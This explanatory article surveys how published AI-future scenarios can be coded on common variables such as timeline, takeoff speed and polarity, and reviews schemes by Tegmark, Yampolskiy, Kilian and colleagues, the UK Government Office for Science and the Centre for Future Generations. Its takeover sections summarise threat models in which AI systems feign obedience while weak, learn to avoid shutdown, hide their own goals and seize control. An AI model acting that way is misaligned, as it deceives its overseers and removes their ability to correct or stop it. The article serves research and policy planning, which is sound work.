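# Coding published AI scenarios on common variables to find gaps

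## What it means to code AI scenarios

An AI scenario is a description of how events could lead to a particular future with advanced AI, offered without a claim that this future is the most likely. Governments, research institutes and individual writers have published many of them. In some, a single system escapes human control within weeks. In others, the technology stalls or spreads gradually, with no clear turning point. Coding these scenarios means reading each one and recording, under written rules, how it answers a fixed set of questions, such as how soon powerful AI arrives and who ends up in charge. The answers go into a table, where readers can see which scenarios resemble each other and which combinations of answers no author has written about.

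### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast attaches a date or a probability to an event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review published by the research organisation RAND, cites a typical example from a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The survey's median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) describes scenario building, by contrast, as writing plausible narratives, each with its own assumptions, to show the reader a range of futures instead of one fixed outcome. The RAND review compares this to defence planning, where planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how probable it is, because the crisis is plausible and would demand a great deal of preparation.

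Scenarios and forecasts are not always distinct. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) places scenario analysis outside both main families of forecasting technique, the statistical and the judgmental, but lists it among the judgmental methods in its table of results. AI 2027 is a narrative about the arrival of superhuman AI, but it also aims for predictions concrete enough to "evaluate years later who was right". A coder can handle this overlap by recording only what a text describes, not how firmly its author believes it, or by recording the author's confidence in a separate column.

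### From text to table

A *variable* is something coders compare across scenarios. One example is takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Another is polarity, which is whether decisive power ends with one actor (unipolar) or several (multipolar). The permitted answers on a variable are its *values*. The *codebook* contains the written rules for assigning values to a text. Applying those rules produces the *coded table*, which has one row for each scenario and one column for each variable.

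In a toy version with three invented scenarios, the codebook defines a takeoff as fast if it lasts less than one year and slow otherwise.

| Scenario | Events | Takeoff speed | Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Overnight* | One company's system goes from human-level to far beyond it in three weeks, and the company ends up with all decisive power | fast | unipolar |
| *Long Handover* | Over twenty years, states and firms pass their work to ever better machines, and none gains the upper hand | slow | multipolar |
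| *Photo Finish* | Four rival laboratories reach human-level AI in the same spring; eighteen months later all four have systems far beyond it and hold each other in check | slow | multipolar |

A *configuration*, or cell, is a combination of one value for each variable. Two variables with two values each give four configurations. Of the three scenarios, one is fast and unipolar and two are slow and multipolar, which leaves two configurations empty. An *empty region* is a configuration, or group of configurations, that no scenario in the coded collection (the *corpus*) occupies.

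A *gap* is an empty region that is possible and worth describing. Slow and unipolar looks like one, since a single state might gain control of AI over two decades and no scenario in this tiny corpus describes that. Fast and multipolar is more contentious, because someone who thinks the first laboratory to reach a fast takeoff always wins will consider the combination impossible.

Moving the boundary between fast and slow from one year to two makes *Photo Finish* a fast scenario. This fills the fast and multipolar cell and raises coverage (the share of configurations that the corpus occupies) from a half to three quarters, although the scenarios themselves haven't changed. A funder who relied on the one-year table might therefore have paid for a fast, multipolar scenario when, under the two-year rule, one already existed.

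### How quickly configurations multiply

The number of configurations is the product of the numbers of values the variables can take. Five variables with three values each give 243 configurations, and ten give 59,049. In a table with one cell per configuration, a hundred published scenarios would fill at most 41 per cent of the smaller table and about 0.17 per cent of the larger, even if no two shared a cell. Nearly every cell in the larger table would be empty whatever the authors wrote, so a researcher could learn almost nothing about what they had neglected from a list of empty cells.

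Convergence Analysis, an AI governance group, reviewed several published scenario grids. Hua and Belfield's five variables for testing European competition law against AI development yield 486 combinations, and the fourteen variables of Kilian and colleagues yield 15,116,544. Convergence Analysis puts the limit for reasoning directly about combinations at around four to six variables.

Convergence Analysis points out that scenario variables interact. Looking at one variable at a time, which is more or less what Hua and Belfield did, avoids the large number of combinations but misses these interactions. One example involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level or better. Considered separately, AGI in twenty years may seem preferable to AGI in five, and easy technical safety is certainly preferable to hard. But if safety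 turns out to be easy, AGI in five years might be better. Only a table that keeps the values together can show such a preference, so the coder has to code configurations and choose a small number of variables carefully.

### Morphological analysis

Most of these grids use morphological analysis, a method the astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed from the 1930s onwards. Voros (2017) sets out the procedure in *On a Morphology of Contact Scenario Space*. The analyst lists the variables that describe a problem, gives each a handful of values that are as independent and mutually exclusive as possible, and generates every combination, or configuration. The analyst then checks the values in pairs and removes every configuration that contains an impossible pair. Ten variables with three values each produce 59,049 configurations but only 405 pairs to check, and ruling out a single pair removes 6,561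 configurations. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) scores each pair from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency), using arguments from the language model Claude but leaving the final judgements to the researchers.

This efficiency is also a risk for anyone looking for gaps, because one mistaken judgment about a pair deletes thousands of cells before anybody has looked at them. Voros skipped the check for this sort of reason. His subject, the discovery of extraterrestrial life, was so uncharted that he preferred to keep every combination at the start and rule out incoherent ones case by case.

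### Building scenarios and coding them

Coding a scenario means taking a text that somebody else has finished and finding the cell of the grid where it belongs. Most people who draw up such a grid want to build scenarios from it instead, so they pick a few promising cells and write a story for each. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for Future Generations arrived at their five futures partly in this way. The five scenarios in the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* from GO-Science, the British government's science office, also start from a set of critical uncertainties.

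The difference affects how much one can trust the table. A builder who sets out to write a slow, multipolar future knows its values before writing it, but a coder has to find them in prose that may give no dates or may use "takeoff" in an unusual sense. In a built set, the empty cells are combinations the builder skipped, usually because two hundred scenarios would be too many to read. In a coded corpus, they are supposed to show what the literature has left out, which they can do only if the coder has collected the right texts and read them correctly.

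Voros's paper is a good illustration of coding, although its subject is far from AI. He generated 1,728 configurations from seven variables, then used the same grid to code existing search programmes, proposals by other scientists and several films. He coded *Contact*, the 1997 film about a radio message from space, on five variables: an intelligent sender, an electromagnetic sign, sent intentionally, from the solar neighbourhood, making direct contact. He left open the sender's physical nature (three possible values) and the scale of its energy use (four). The film therefore fits twelve configurations, and computing coverage would require a rule for whether it fills all twelve, one, or none.

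A harder case was Allen Tough's suggestion that a smart probe from another civilisation might already have reached the solar system. Voros had variables for the complexity and the nature of the "entity", but he could not decide whether the entity here was the machine or its makers. The codes depend on the answer, so he left most of them blank. AI scenarios raise the same problem when either a company or the system it has built could be considered the one in power.

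Voros also used his grid to generate ideas by varying the values at random. One combination described engineering on the scale of a whole galaxy, somewhere outside the Milky Way. This led him to propose that astronomers look more closely at Hoag's Object, a ring-shaped galaxy, though he grants that the natural explanations of its shape remain viable. The example is fairly persuasive evidence that a grid can prompt a thought its user would not otherwise have had. It is not evidence that the literature had missed the idea, since he coded only a sample of examples.

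### Why people want such a map

One reason to code scenarios is the suspicion that published futures cluster together. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) uses the biologist Drew Endy's phrase "the half pipe of doom" to describe how attention goes to the utopian and dystopian extremes, and he calls for more mapping of the space between them. He argues that no tool reliably predicts the future of AI, but that tools can widen the range of futures people consider. A single scenario exercise covers only part of that range. According to *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019), traditional methods produce between two and eight scenarios, and a less common technique that links scenarios into networks typically produces 30 to 50. Even 50 scenarios would leave at least 193 cells of a 243-cell table empty. Pooling scenarios from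 many authors could fill more of the table, but it requires coding them on common variables.

Common variables would also help when authors use the same words for different things, or different words for the same thing. Sarma and colleagues note that the survey with a median forecast of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task had a median of 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two milestones sound similar, but the medians are 69 years apart. Two scenarios that both feature "AGI by 2040" could differ as much, and a codebook that ties the timeline to a stated level of capability would show the difference. It would not end the disagreement. The RAND researchers find that people with similar training, looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions when the definitions are held fixed.

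The table can also be used to test plans. A ministry with a draft policy can ask how it would fare in each occupied region and in the plausible empty ones, which guards against planning only for the future that feels comfortable. However, the table cannot supply probabilities. Convergence Analysis expects that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, so the planner has to judge which scenarios are likelier. The number of stories in each cell is no guide to that, because it measures what authors chose to write about. Globaia's *How It Could Go*, an interactive web page, shows how easily frequency can be confused with likelihood. It plots 34 AI futures by how much control humans keep and how well they fare, and presents it as a discovery that most of these scenarios involve surrendering control. But eight of the 34 were included as routes to an AI takeover, so the cluster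 is at least partly a product of what Globaia decided to plot.

### What exists so far

Work on AI futures includes classification schemes, scenario sets and lists. *60+ Possible Futures* is a list of brainstormed futures grouped under headings, and its author invited readers to send in any missing ones that had at least a 0.01 per cent chance of happening. Globaia's chart is closer to a coded table because it places every entry on two variables, but it provides no codebook that a second person could use to check the positions.

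Two studies from neighbouring fields come closer in method. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) is a systematic review of 59 computing papers that use scenarios, and three of its authors refined the variable definitions until they agreed on all of them. Many of the variables concern how researchers made and used the scenarios, such as who wrote them and who evaluated them. For *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), a study of generative AI in the news, two authors independently coded 30 scenarios written by participants and merged their schemes, and one of them coded the rest. The team then settled the scheme by discussion over three long meetings. Such discussion can improve a codebook, but it does not measure intercoder reliability, which is how much independent coders agree on the same texts beyond what chance would produce.

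A short search in October 2026, with six queries split between a preprint server and the open web, found no study that codes a broad corpus of AI scenarios by many authors, reports how well its coders agreed, and computes how much of the table the corpus covers. With so few queries, the search could have missed a study that uses different terms, or a spreadsheet that nobody wrote up.

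## Existing classifications of AI risk scenarios

Researchers have been classifying AI futures for more than a decade, usually to understand what might go wrong and seldom to find futures nobody has described. Their schemes take three forms. A list names types of future. A tree sorts futures into types through a series of questions, where the answer to one question determines whether the next one arises. A grid applies every question to every future, so it has a cell for each combination of answers, including combinations that no known future fits. Lists and trees have no such empty cells, so anyone looking for gaps needs a grid or has to turn a list or tree into one.

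### Lists of types

*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes the twelve possible futures in Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* in about a sentence each. In Benevolent Dictator, an AI runs society under strict rules and most people approve. In Enslaved God, humans confine a superintelligent AI and use it to produce technology and wealth. Four of the twelve contain no superintelligence. In Egalitarian Utopia, humans, cyborgs and uploaded human minds live together peacefully after abolishing property. In the other three, a surveillance state bans research toward superintelligence (1984), people return to a pre-technological life (Reversion), or humanity destroys itself by other means before creating superintelligence (Self-destruction).

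The list of twelve futures is broad, but it doesn't sort them by any variables, so a reader can't tell which futures are missing. To make gaps easier to see, the table below sorts the six futures in which AI ends up with decisive power by whether one AI or several hold that power and by whether humans survive.

| | One AI in control | Several AIs in control |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans survive** | Benevolent Dictator, Gatekeeper, Protector God, Zookeeper | none |
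| **Humans die out** | Conquerors | Descendants |

No future on the list has several AIs in control with humans still alive. But the table depends on how the coder reads Conquerors. In Conn's summary, "AI" takes control, which could mean one system or many. If the coder reads it as many, Conquerors moves to the same cell as Descendants, and the cell for extinction caused by a single AI, probably the most familiar AI story, is then empty too.

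Another list, in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), sorts expert opinions into three schools of thought, two of which involve a decisive shift in power. In one, the first actor to develop sufficiently advanced AI gains a large enough strategic lead to disarm its rivals easily. In the other, the extinction doctrine, humanity permanently loses control of a superintelligence. The extinction doctrine covers both a sudden takeover by one system that had pretended to cooperate and a gradual transfer of control to many systems. It groups experts by the outcome they expect, so a coder who used it as a variable would not record takeoff speed or polarity.

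### A tree of outcomes

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) arrange AI futures as a tree with four yes-or-no questions. The tree starts from transformative AI (TAI), which they define as AI that can perform every economically valuable task better than humans.

1. Does TAI arrive within a chosen period? If not, growth continues much as before.
2. Does TAI take over the most important decisions? If not, growth speeds up but does not explode.
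3. Do its goals conflict with long-run human flourishing? If so, the result is "doom", meaning extinction or permanent disempowerment.
4. If its goals are good at first, can it correct them as circumstances and knowledge change? If not, doom comes later. If so, the result is "cornucopia", an age of abundance.

A tree is well suited to probabilities. Let p₁ be the probability that TAI arrives, p₂ that it then takes over, p₃ that it is then misaligned, and p₄ that an initially aligned system cannot correct its goals. The probability of doom is the sum of the two paths that lead there:

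p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are one half, the total is about 19 per cent. Growiec and Prettner also give an example in which TAI is certain to arrive, takeover and misalignment each have a probability of 0.3, and p₄ is 0.5. This total is about 20 per cent. The totals are nearly equal, but in the first case there is an even chance that TAI never arrives, while in the second there is a 70 per cent chance that it arrives and humans stay in charge.

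A tree is much less useful for finding gaps. Growiec and Prettner's tree asks four yes-or-no questions, which would give a grid of sixteen cells, but it has only five endings because some answers stop the questioning. "No TAI" covers eight of the sixteen cells, "no takeover" four, and "misaligned from the start" two. The combined cells include a misaligned TAI that humans keep under control and a takeover by AI too narrow to count as TAI. Growiec and Prettner assume that AI poses no existential risk unless TAI arrives, so a takeover by narrow AI has no ending of its own. A reader could easily miss this because every branch leads to a named ending.

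The tree also has no question about polarity. Growiec and Prettner argue that one TAI may eventually dominate even if several appear together, because software copies perfectly and small differences in intelligence compound. This prediction may be right, but a classification that relies on it can't accommodate a scenario in which several systems stay evenly matched. Growiec and Prettner also leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, and acknowledge that the total risk must therefore be larger than their analysis suggests.

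### Grids of causes and risks

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015), an early classification, sorts AI systems by when they became dangerous and what caused it. Its grid has two values for timing and four for cause, and Yampolskiy gives examples for all eight cells.

| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before deployment** | Military robots and cyber weapons | Goals that conflict with human values | An AI decoded from an extraterrestrial signal | A system that improves itself and develops its own goals |
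| **After deployment** | Hackers reverse a system's objective | A system misunderstands a spoken command | A cosmic ray flips a bit that kept the system friendly | A system passes every test for years, then takes over |

The extraterrestrial signal and the cosmic ray seem to be there to fill two otherwise empty cells, so the full grid doesn't show that other authors have written scenarios of every type.

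The meaning of the timing values also changes between columns. Yampolskiy says the line between before and after deployment is blurry for self-improving AI, so in that column he suggests using the point when the system passes human intelligence instead. He also says that most problems would fit several categories, and that he placed each one where it seemed most likely to occur. His grid doesn't cover how fast events unfold, how many actors end up with power, or what happens to people afterwards.

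*The AI risk repository* (2024), a review with a database of AI risks, adopted Yampolskiy's grid as the initial framework for its classification of causes. It chose his work because it was simple, comprehensive, clearly defined and, with 116 citations, the fifth most cited of the papers the review had identified. In this "best-fit" procedure, coders start with an existing framework and change it where the material does not fit. This saves a lot of work, but somebody has to notice a missing question, such as takeoff speed, before the framework can include it. The unit of coding is also smaller than a scenario. For example, using a language model to write fake political news counts as a danger that arises on purpose after deployment, and a story with several turning points would need several entries.

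Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses more variables. There are six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. The seven variables are:

- whether the harm is intentional
- whether it comes from an AI's competence or its failure
- whether humans, AI or both cause it
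- whether one agent or several are involved
- whether the causal path is linear
- whether the harm reaches outsiders
- whether it is a direct or a secondary effect

These give 192 configurations. Chin selected the six risks partly because their combinations differ, so their spread across the table is not evidence about what the literature covers.

Several entries show how much the coding depends on judgment. Environmental damage is coded "variable" in three columns, and if that means every value is possible, the risk fits twelve configurations. For gradual loss of control, Chin codes competence as "variable" in the discussion but "competent" in the summary table. Chin also says that surveillance by an authoritarian regime has similar values to a biological attack, but the two come about in such different ways that a planner would be unlikely to treat them as the same scenario.

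Chin uses "polarity" to mean the number of agents whose actions cause the harm, not who holds decisive power at the end. If many interacting systems caused a disaster that left a single government in charge, Chin would classify the scenario as multi-agent, even though the outcome would be unipolar.

Chin also describes an older grid by Turchin and Denkenberger, which classifies scenarios by the level of AI and by who is acting. The AI can be narrow, young or mature. The agents can be humans, an AI, a human and an AI together, many agents, or none, which makes fifteen cells. The level of AI gives a rough order of events but no dates, so two scenarios about mature AI could be a century apart and still share a cell.

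### A grid of takeover stories

The classification closest to coding published scenarios covers seven prominent stories of AI takeover, in which AI systems with undesirable goals come to make the most consequential decisions. Three variables distinguish most of these stories. The first is speed, which is fast if AI capabilities jump suddenly, well beyond the previous trend, though definitions of takeoff speed differ. The second is polarity, which is whether one AI system takes over or many do. The third is the kind of misalignment. In outer misalignment, the goal that developers train a system to pursue fails to capture what people want. In inner misalignment, the system learns a different goal from the one it was trained to pursue.

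| | Outer misalignment | Inner misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast, one system** | Brain in a box, outer version | Brain in a box, inner version |
| **Fast, many systems** | Flash Economy | none |
| **Slow, one system** | Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage (either kind) | Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage (either kind) |
| **Slow, many systems** | What failure looks like, part 1; Another (outer) alignment failure story; Production Web | What failure looks like, part 2 |

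"Brain in a box" is the classic story of a single system that rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's. In Andrew Critch's Flash Economy, several systems become superintelligent within months and divide the world's industries among themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo's soft takeoff story starts with many systems spread across the economy. One then buys more hardware, improves itself, and pulls ahead until it can defeat all opposition.

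Kokotajlo does not specify the kind of misalignment. The stories therefore fill seven, six or five of the eight cells, depending on whether his counts toward both possible cells, one or neither. The cell for a fast takeover by many inner-misaligned systems is empty however his story is counted. Nothing obviously rules out such a future, since several laboratories could reach superintelligence in the same few months, each with a system pursuing a goal that nobody chose. The grid's compilers warned that they were interpreting other people's stories and might have misread some.

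The compilers also considered other variables, including agency (how far a system carries out long-term plans on its own) and generality (how wide its abilities are). They left both out of the grid because all seven stories feature highly agentic, generally capable AI, so neither variable helps to tell them apart. This makes sense for a guide to existing stories, but it hides a large gap. If agency and generality each had two values, the table would grow from 8 cells to 32, and at least 25 would be empty. The compilers had noticed part of this gap. They asked for more stories about takeovers by agentic but narrow AI, which few people seemed to have discussed, and they dismissed takeovers by non-agentic AI as implausible. Choosing variables because existing scenarios differ on them tends to exclude those on which every author has made the same assumption.

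Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett surveyed AI safety and governance researchers using a list that included some of the same stories. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among possible causes. On average, respondents gave 16 per cent to a brain-in-a-box superintelligence, 18 per cent to part 1 of "What failure looks like" and 16 per cent to part 2. War and misuse received 26 per cent, and "other" 25 per cent. That is a large residual, although some respondents described their "other" scenario as a variation on one of the named stories. The answers give a rough idea of how much the researchers thought the list had missed, but they don't show which combinations were missing, as a grid could.

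### A grid with fifteen million cells

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) uses a broad set of fourteen variables, including timeline, takeoff speed, governance, the region where advanced AI first appears and the kind of breakthrough that speeds it up. The text gives the total number of values for these variables as 47, but the calculation that yields fifteen million combinations uses 46.

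Kilian and colleagues derived four futures from survey ratings rather than by coding published scenarios. They asked people with varying expertise in AI risk to rate each value separately, and received 79 responses on likelihood and 42 on impact. They then averaged the ratings for pairs of values and used a clustering algorithm to group pairs with similar scores. Each of the resulting groups became one future, and the four range from low impact (Balancing Act) to very high impact (Emergence).

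People rated each value separately, not in pairs. Fast takeoff received 0.45 for likelihood and centralised development 0.38, so they average about 0.42 whether or not a fast takeoff makes centralised development more likely. Values are grouped into the same future largely because people gave them similar scores. One of the four futures, Accelerating Change, combines powerful technology monopolies and competing blocs of nations with improving safety standards. Kilian and colleagues say that similar scenarios rarely include some of its conditions. This combination could be a neglected future, but it could just as well be a side effect of the averaging.

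Kilian and colleagues linked values with strongly correlated ratings and found two groups of values. One leaned towards slow takeoff and widely distributed AI, the other towards fast takeoff and centralised AI. If authors make the same associations as these respondents, stories that combine fast takeoff with widely distributed AI, or slow takeoff with centralised AI, may be relatively scarce, though only a coded corpus could confirm this.

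The codebook would also need changes before anyone could apply it to texts. Its shortest timeline places human-level AI before 2040 and its middle one between 2035 and 2070, so a scenario in which it arrives in 2037 fits both. Among the technical risks, "power-seeking" and "inner alignment" are separate values, but a system that secretly pursues its own goal by gathering resources has both problems. Respondents rated the likelihood of the three timelines at 42, 66 and 43 per cent, which can't be probabilities of alternative futures because they add up to 151 per cent.

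### One story in three schemes

"What failure looks like", by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is a useful test because it has two parts with different causes.

In part 1, AI systems gradually take over tasks such as law enforcement and running companies. Their developers train them on easily measured goals, such as fewer reported crimes, which can differ from what people want, such as fewer actual crimes. Competition keeps firms and states deploying the systems even though some people warn about the consequences. Humans lose control without any single moment at which it happens. They may survive, but with little say over the future.

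In Part 2, AI systems spread just as gradually, but they learn goals unrelated to their training, such as avoiding shutdown. They obey while they are weak. Then a war, natural disaster or cyber attack sets off a chain of failures in automated systems, and people find they can no longer get rid of the AIs.

The grid of takeover stories separates the two parts, because part 1 involves outer misalignment and part 2 inner misalignment. It also records the slow pace and the large number of systems. However, part 1 shares its cell with Production Web, so a coder using this grid would record the two stories as identical. In Production Web, AI systems maximise industrial output and use up the water and oxygen that humans need. Extinction is the only likely ending there, whereas in part 1 the systems have a decent chance of leaving some humans alone.

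On Growiec and Prettner's tree, both parts follow the same path, in which TAI arrives, takes over and is misaligned. Part 1 counts as a takeover because Growiec and Prettner include cases where people voluntarily give up decisions to AI. The tree shows that the disaster requires both a loss of control and misaligned goals. It leaves out the pace, the number of systems and the difference between the parts. It also puts humans surviving without power and human extinction under the same ending.

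Yampolskiy's grid records that nobody intended the harm. Part 1 belongs under "by mistake", either before deployment, when developers choose the wrong objective, or after deployment, when that objective causes harm. Part 2 could also go there, but Yampolskiy places feigned obedience followed by takeover under "independently, after deployment", so a second coder could reasonably choose that cell. The grid has no place for the commercial and international competition that drives the story, since the "environment" column is for things like cosmic rays.

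Part 1 also fills the empty cell in the table made from Tegmark's list, which is the cell for scenarios where several AIs are in control and humans survive. This combination is therefore missing from Tegmark's twelve futures but not from the literature as a whole.

### Which schemes cover the main variables

Five variables recur in discussions of AI scenarios: timeline, takeoff speed, polarity, alignment outcome and governance. None of these schemes records all five in the way a coder would need. Kilian and colleagues' scheme comes closest, and it is the only one to cover timeline and governance fully, but its technical risk variable records which alignment problem proves hardest, not whether anyone solves it. Chin, for example, lists policy measures that could reduce each risk, but not what governments do as events unfold. In the table, "partly" means that a scheme covers something related,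 or that its descriptions only imply the answer.

| Scheme | Form | Timeline | Takeoff speed | Polarity | Alignment outcome | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark's futures, as summarised by Conn | list | no | no | partly | partly | partly |
| Growiec and Prettner | tree | partly (arrival by a cut-off date) | no | no | yes | no |
| Yampolskiy | grid | no | no | no | partly (causes only) | no |
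| Turchin and Denkenberger | grid | no | no | partly (number of agents) | no | no |
| Chin | grid | no | no | partly (number of agents) | no | no |
| Grid of takeover stories | grid | no | yes | yes | partly (kind of misalignment) | no |
| Kilian and colleagues | grid | yes | yes | partly (who develops AI) | partly (hardest problem) | yes |

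## Scenario sets built from a grid of variables

Two teams that built AI scenarios from a grid have published their variables, so a coder has less to infer from the prose. The British Government Office for Science has published a score for every scenario on every variable, in two editions. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, has published exact definitions of its variables and the rules it used to discard combinations, but not the values for each finished scenario.

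### The first British set

The Government Office for Science prepared the first edition, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), quickly in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit. Its staff collected 27 uncertain factors and grouped them into five variables: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. For each variable, they described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. For capability, the low extreme was a system that responds to requests under human oversight, and the high extreme was an early AGI that improves itself and sets its own goals.

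Five variables with two extremes each give 32 combinations. The team tested each extreme against every other and removed 19 combinations as implausible or incoherent. Experts then voted on the remaining 13 and picked five that seemed diverse and interesting, so the other eight are missing only because they lost a vote. The office called using only two values unrealistically simple, and the finished scenarios have scores from 1 to 5.

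| 2023 variable | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Unpredictable Advanced AI | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Access | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Cooperation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Cooperation never rises above 3. The office wanted to test policies against these futures, so it left out any new action by the British government, and it deliberately included no largely benign scenario.

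### Six axes in the 2026 edition

The second edition, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), keeps most of this structure but separates labour displacement from adoption, because how widely people use AI is a different question from what AI does to their jobs. The office defines the two ends of each scale as follows.

| Variable | Score of 1 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones | AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities |
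| Distribution | A few companies and countries monopolise the most advanced AI | Many compete, and everyone can afford the best systems |
| Security | AI often evades human control, and severe misuse is widespread | AI acts as intended, and misuse is rarer and milder |
| Adoption | People use AI regularly, but mainly for certain tasks and with little autonomy | Businesses and households use AI throughout and give it wide autonomy |
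| Displacement | AI mostly helps workers and creates many new roles | AI mostly replaces workers, and few new roles appear |
| Cooperation | Rivalry over military AI causes fragmentation and conflict | Rivalry persists, but nations agree on shared standards |

The five new scenarios have these scores (an annex gives 2, not 3, for distribution in Slow Burn).

| 2026 scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
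|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

AI progress slows in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier. In Open Frontier, though, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) nearly match the best closed ones, spreading both economic opportunity and misuse. In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI roughly matches an average person at most cognitive tasks, but it displaces workers only in Transformation Economy. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost everything, and the leading system hides goals of its own while the United States and China race each other.

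The office defined only the two ends of each scale, so a second coder would have to guess where 2, 3 and 4 begin. Augmented Growth and Take-Off both score 4 on adoption, for example, although about half of businesses use AI in Augmented Growth and most do in Take-Off.

The ends of the scales also moved between editions, because they mark what seemed plausible for 2030 at the time of writing. AI Disappoints (2023) and Slow Burn (2026) both score 1 on capability, but the first describes gradual improvement in systems that wait for instructions, while the second describes AI that writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity. A coder who pooled the two editions without rescoring them would record both scenarios as having the same level of AI.

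The revision dropped the combination of high capability and relatively low use. The earlier scenario Unpredictable Advanced AI described very capable, openly available systems that people used relatively little. The Government Office for Science merged it into Take-Off, where access is restricted and adoption is high. Every 2026 scenario with a capability score of 3 or more now has an adoption score of at least 4. The office concedes that high capability could coexist with low adoption, for instance if access is tightly restricted or legal barriers limit use. A researcher looking for gaps in the 2026 table would soon notice this one, which Unpredictable Advanced AI had roughly filled three years earlier.

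The variables also influence one another. According to the office's glossary, axes should be independent, but an annex lists links between all six. Faster progress tends to lower security because safety measures lag behind. Secure systems may displace more workers because they need less supervision. Some links could run in either direction. Poor security might come with reckless competition, or it might frighten governments into cooperating. These tendencies help explain why certain scores go together, but they are weak grounds for ruling out the opposite combination.

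Other users can change the variables too. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 set, it assumed high capability and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It also redefined global cooperation to include whether Britain builds or buys its AI. A column called "global cooperation" could therefore record different things in two coded tables.

### Nine yes-or-no questions

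The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) worked on its scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025 and published them in July 2025. CFG started with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI policy, investment or research. It kept nine that seemed causally independent of each other and turned each into a yes-or-no question.

| Parameter | "Yes" means |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI reliably completes well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low- to average-paying jobs |
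| Automated AI research | AI can make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster |
| Guardrails | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent misuse on the scale of a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or a 3 per cent change in an election result |
| Scalable alignment | Researchers know how to make AI share its developer's goals even when humans can no longer judge its work |
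| Narrow US lead | The best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open weights | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations |
| Escalating rivalry | The American and Chinese governments have both launched huge projects to gain a decisive advantage |
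| Multilateral agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, EU and China, have a binding framework restricting the most powerful AI |

These definitions are much more exact than the British scales, and two coders would probably agree on what counts as a yes. But the facts needed to apply them are hard to find in a story, because few narratives include the number of operations used to train a model or the factor by which AI has accelerated research.

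CFG dropped some parameters as "upstream", meaning that they matter mainly through their effect on other parameters. One was a discontinuous takeoff, in which a developer goes from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. CFG thought its main effect would be to make misalignment more likely. CFG dropped others as "downstream", meaning that they are mainly consequences. These included job losses, rapid uptake of AI, and whether AI can undermine nuclear deterrence. This sensibly avoids counting the same cause twice, but it means that the nine parameters don't directly record takeoff speed or who ends up with decisive power.

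### From 512 combinations to 210

Nine yes-or-no parameters give 2⁹, or 512, combinations. CFG assessed pairs and triplets of values, and listed four exclusions:

- no automated AI research and no scalable alignment
- escalating rivalry without automated AI research
- a clear front-runner and a narrow US lead, without a multilateral agreement
- powerful open weights with inadequate guardrails

The number of combinations that survive is easiest to find by grouping the parameters that appear in the same rules.

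1. Research, alignment and rivalry have eight combinations. If AI research is automated, all four combinations of alignment and rivalry are allowed. If it isn't, alignment must be solved and rivalry absent, which allows only one. Five of the eight remain.
2. Front-runner, US lead and agreement also have eight combinations, and one is excluded, so seven remain.
3. Open weights and guardrails have four combinations, of which three remain.
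4. None of the rules mentions useful agents, so both values remain.

The total is 2 × 5 × 7 × 3 = 210, about 41 per cent of the original grid. CFG's explanation of the open-weights rule suggests it meant to exclude adequate guardrails instead of inadequate ones, but the total is the same either way.

These rules raise the share of combinations with automated AI research from half to 168 of 210. Slow futures therefore have far fewer cells to occupy than fast ones, so a count of empty cells would make fast futures look more neglected.

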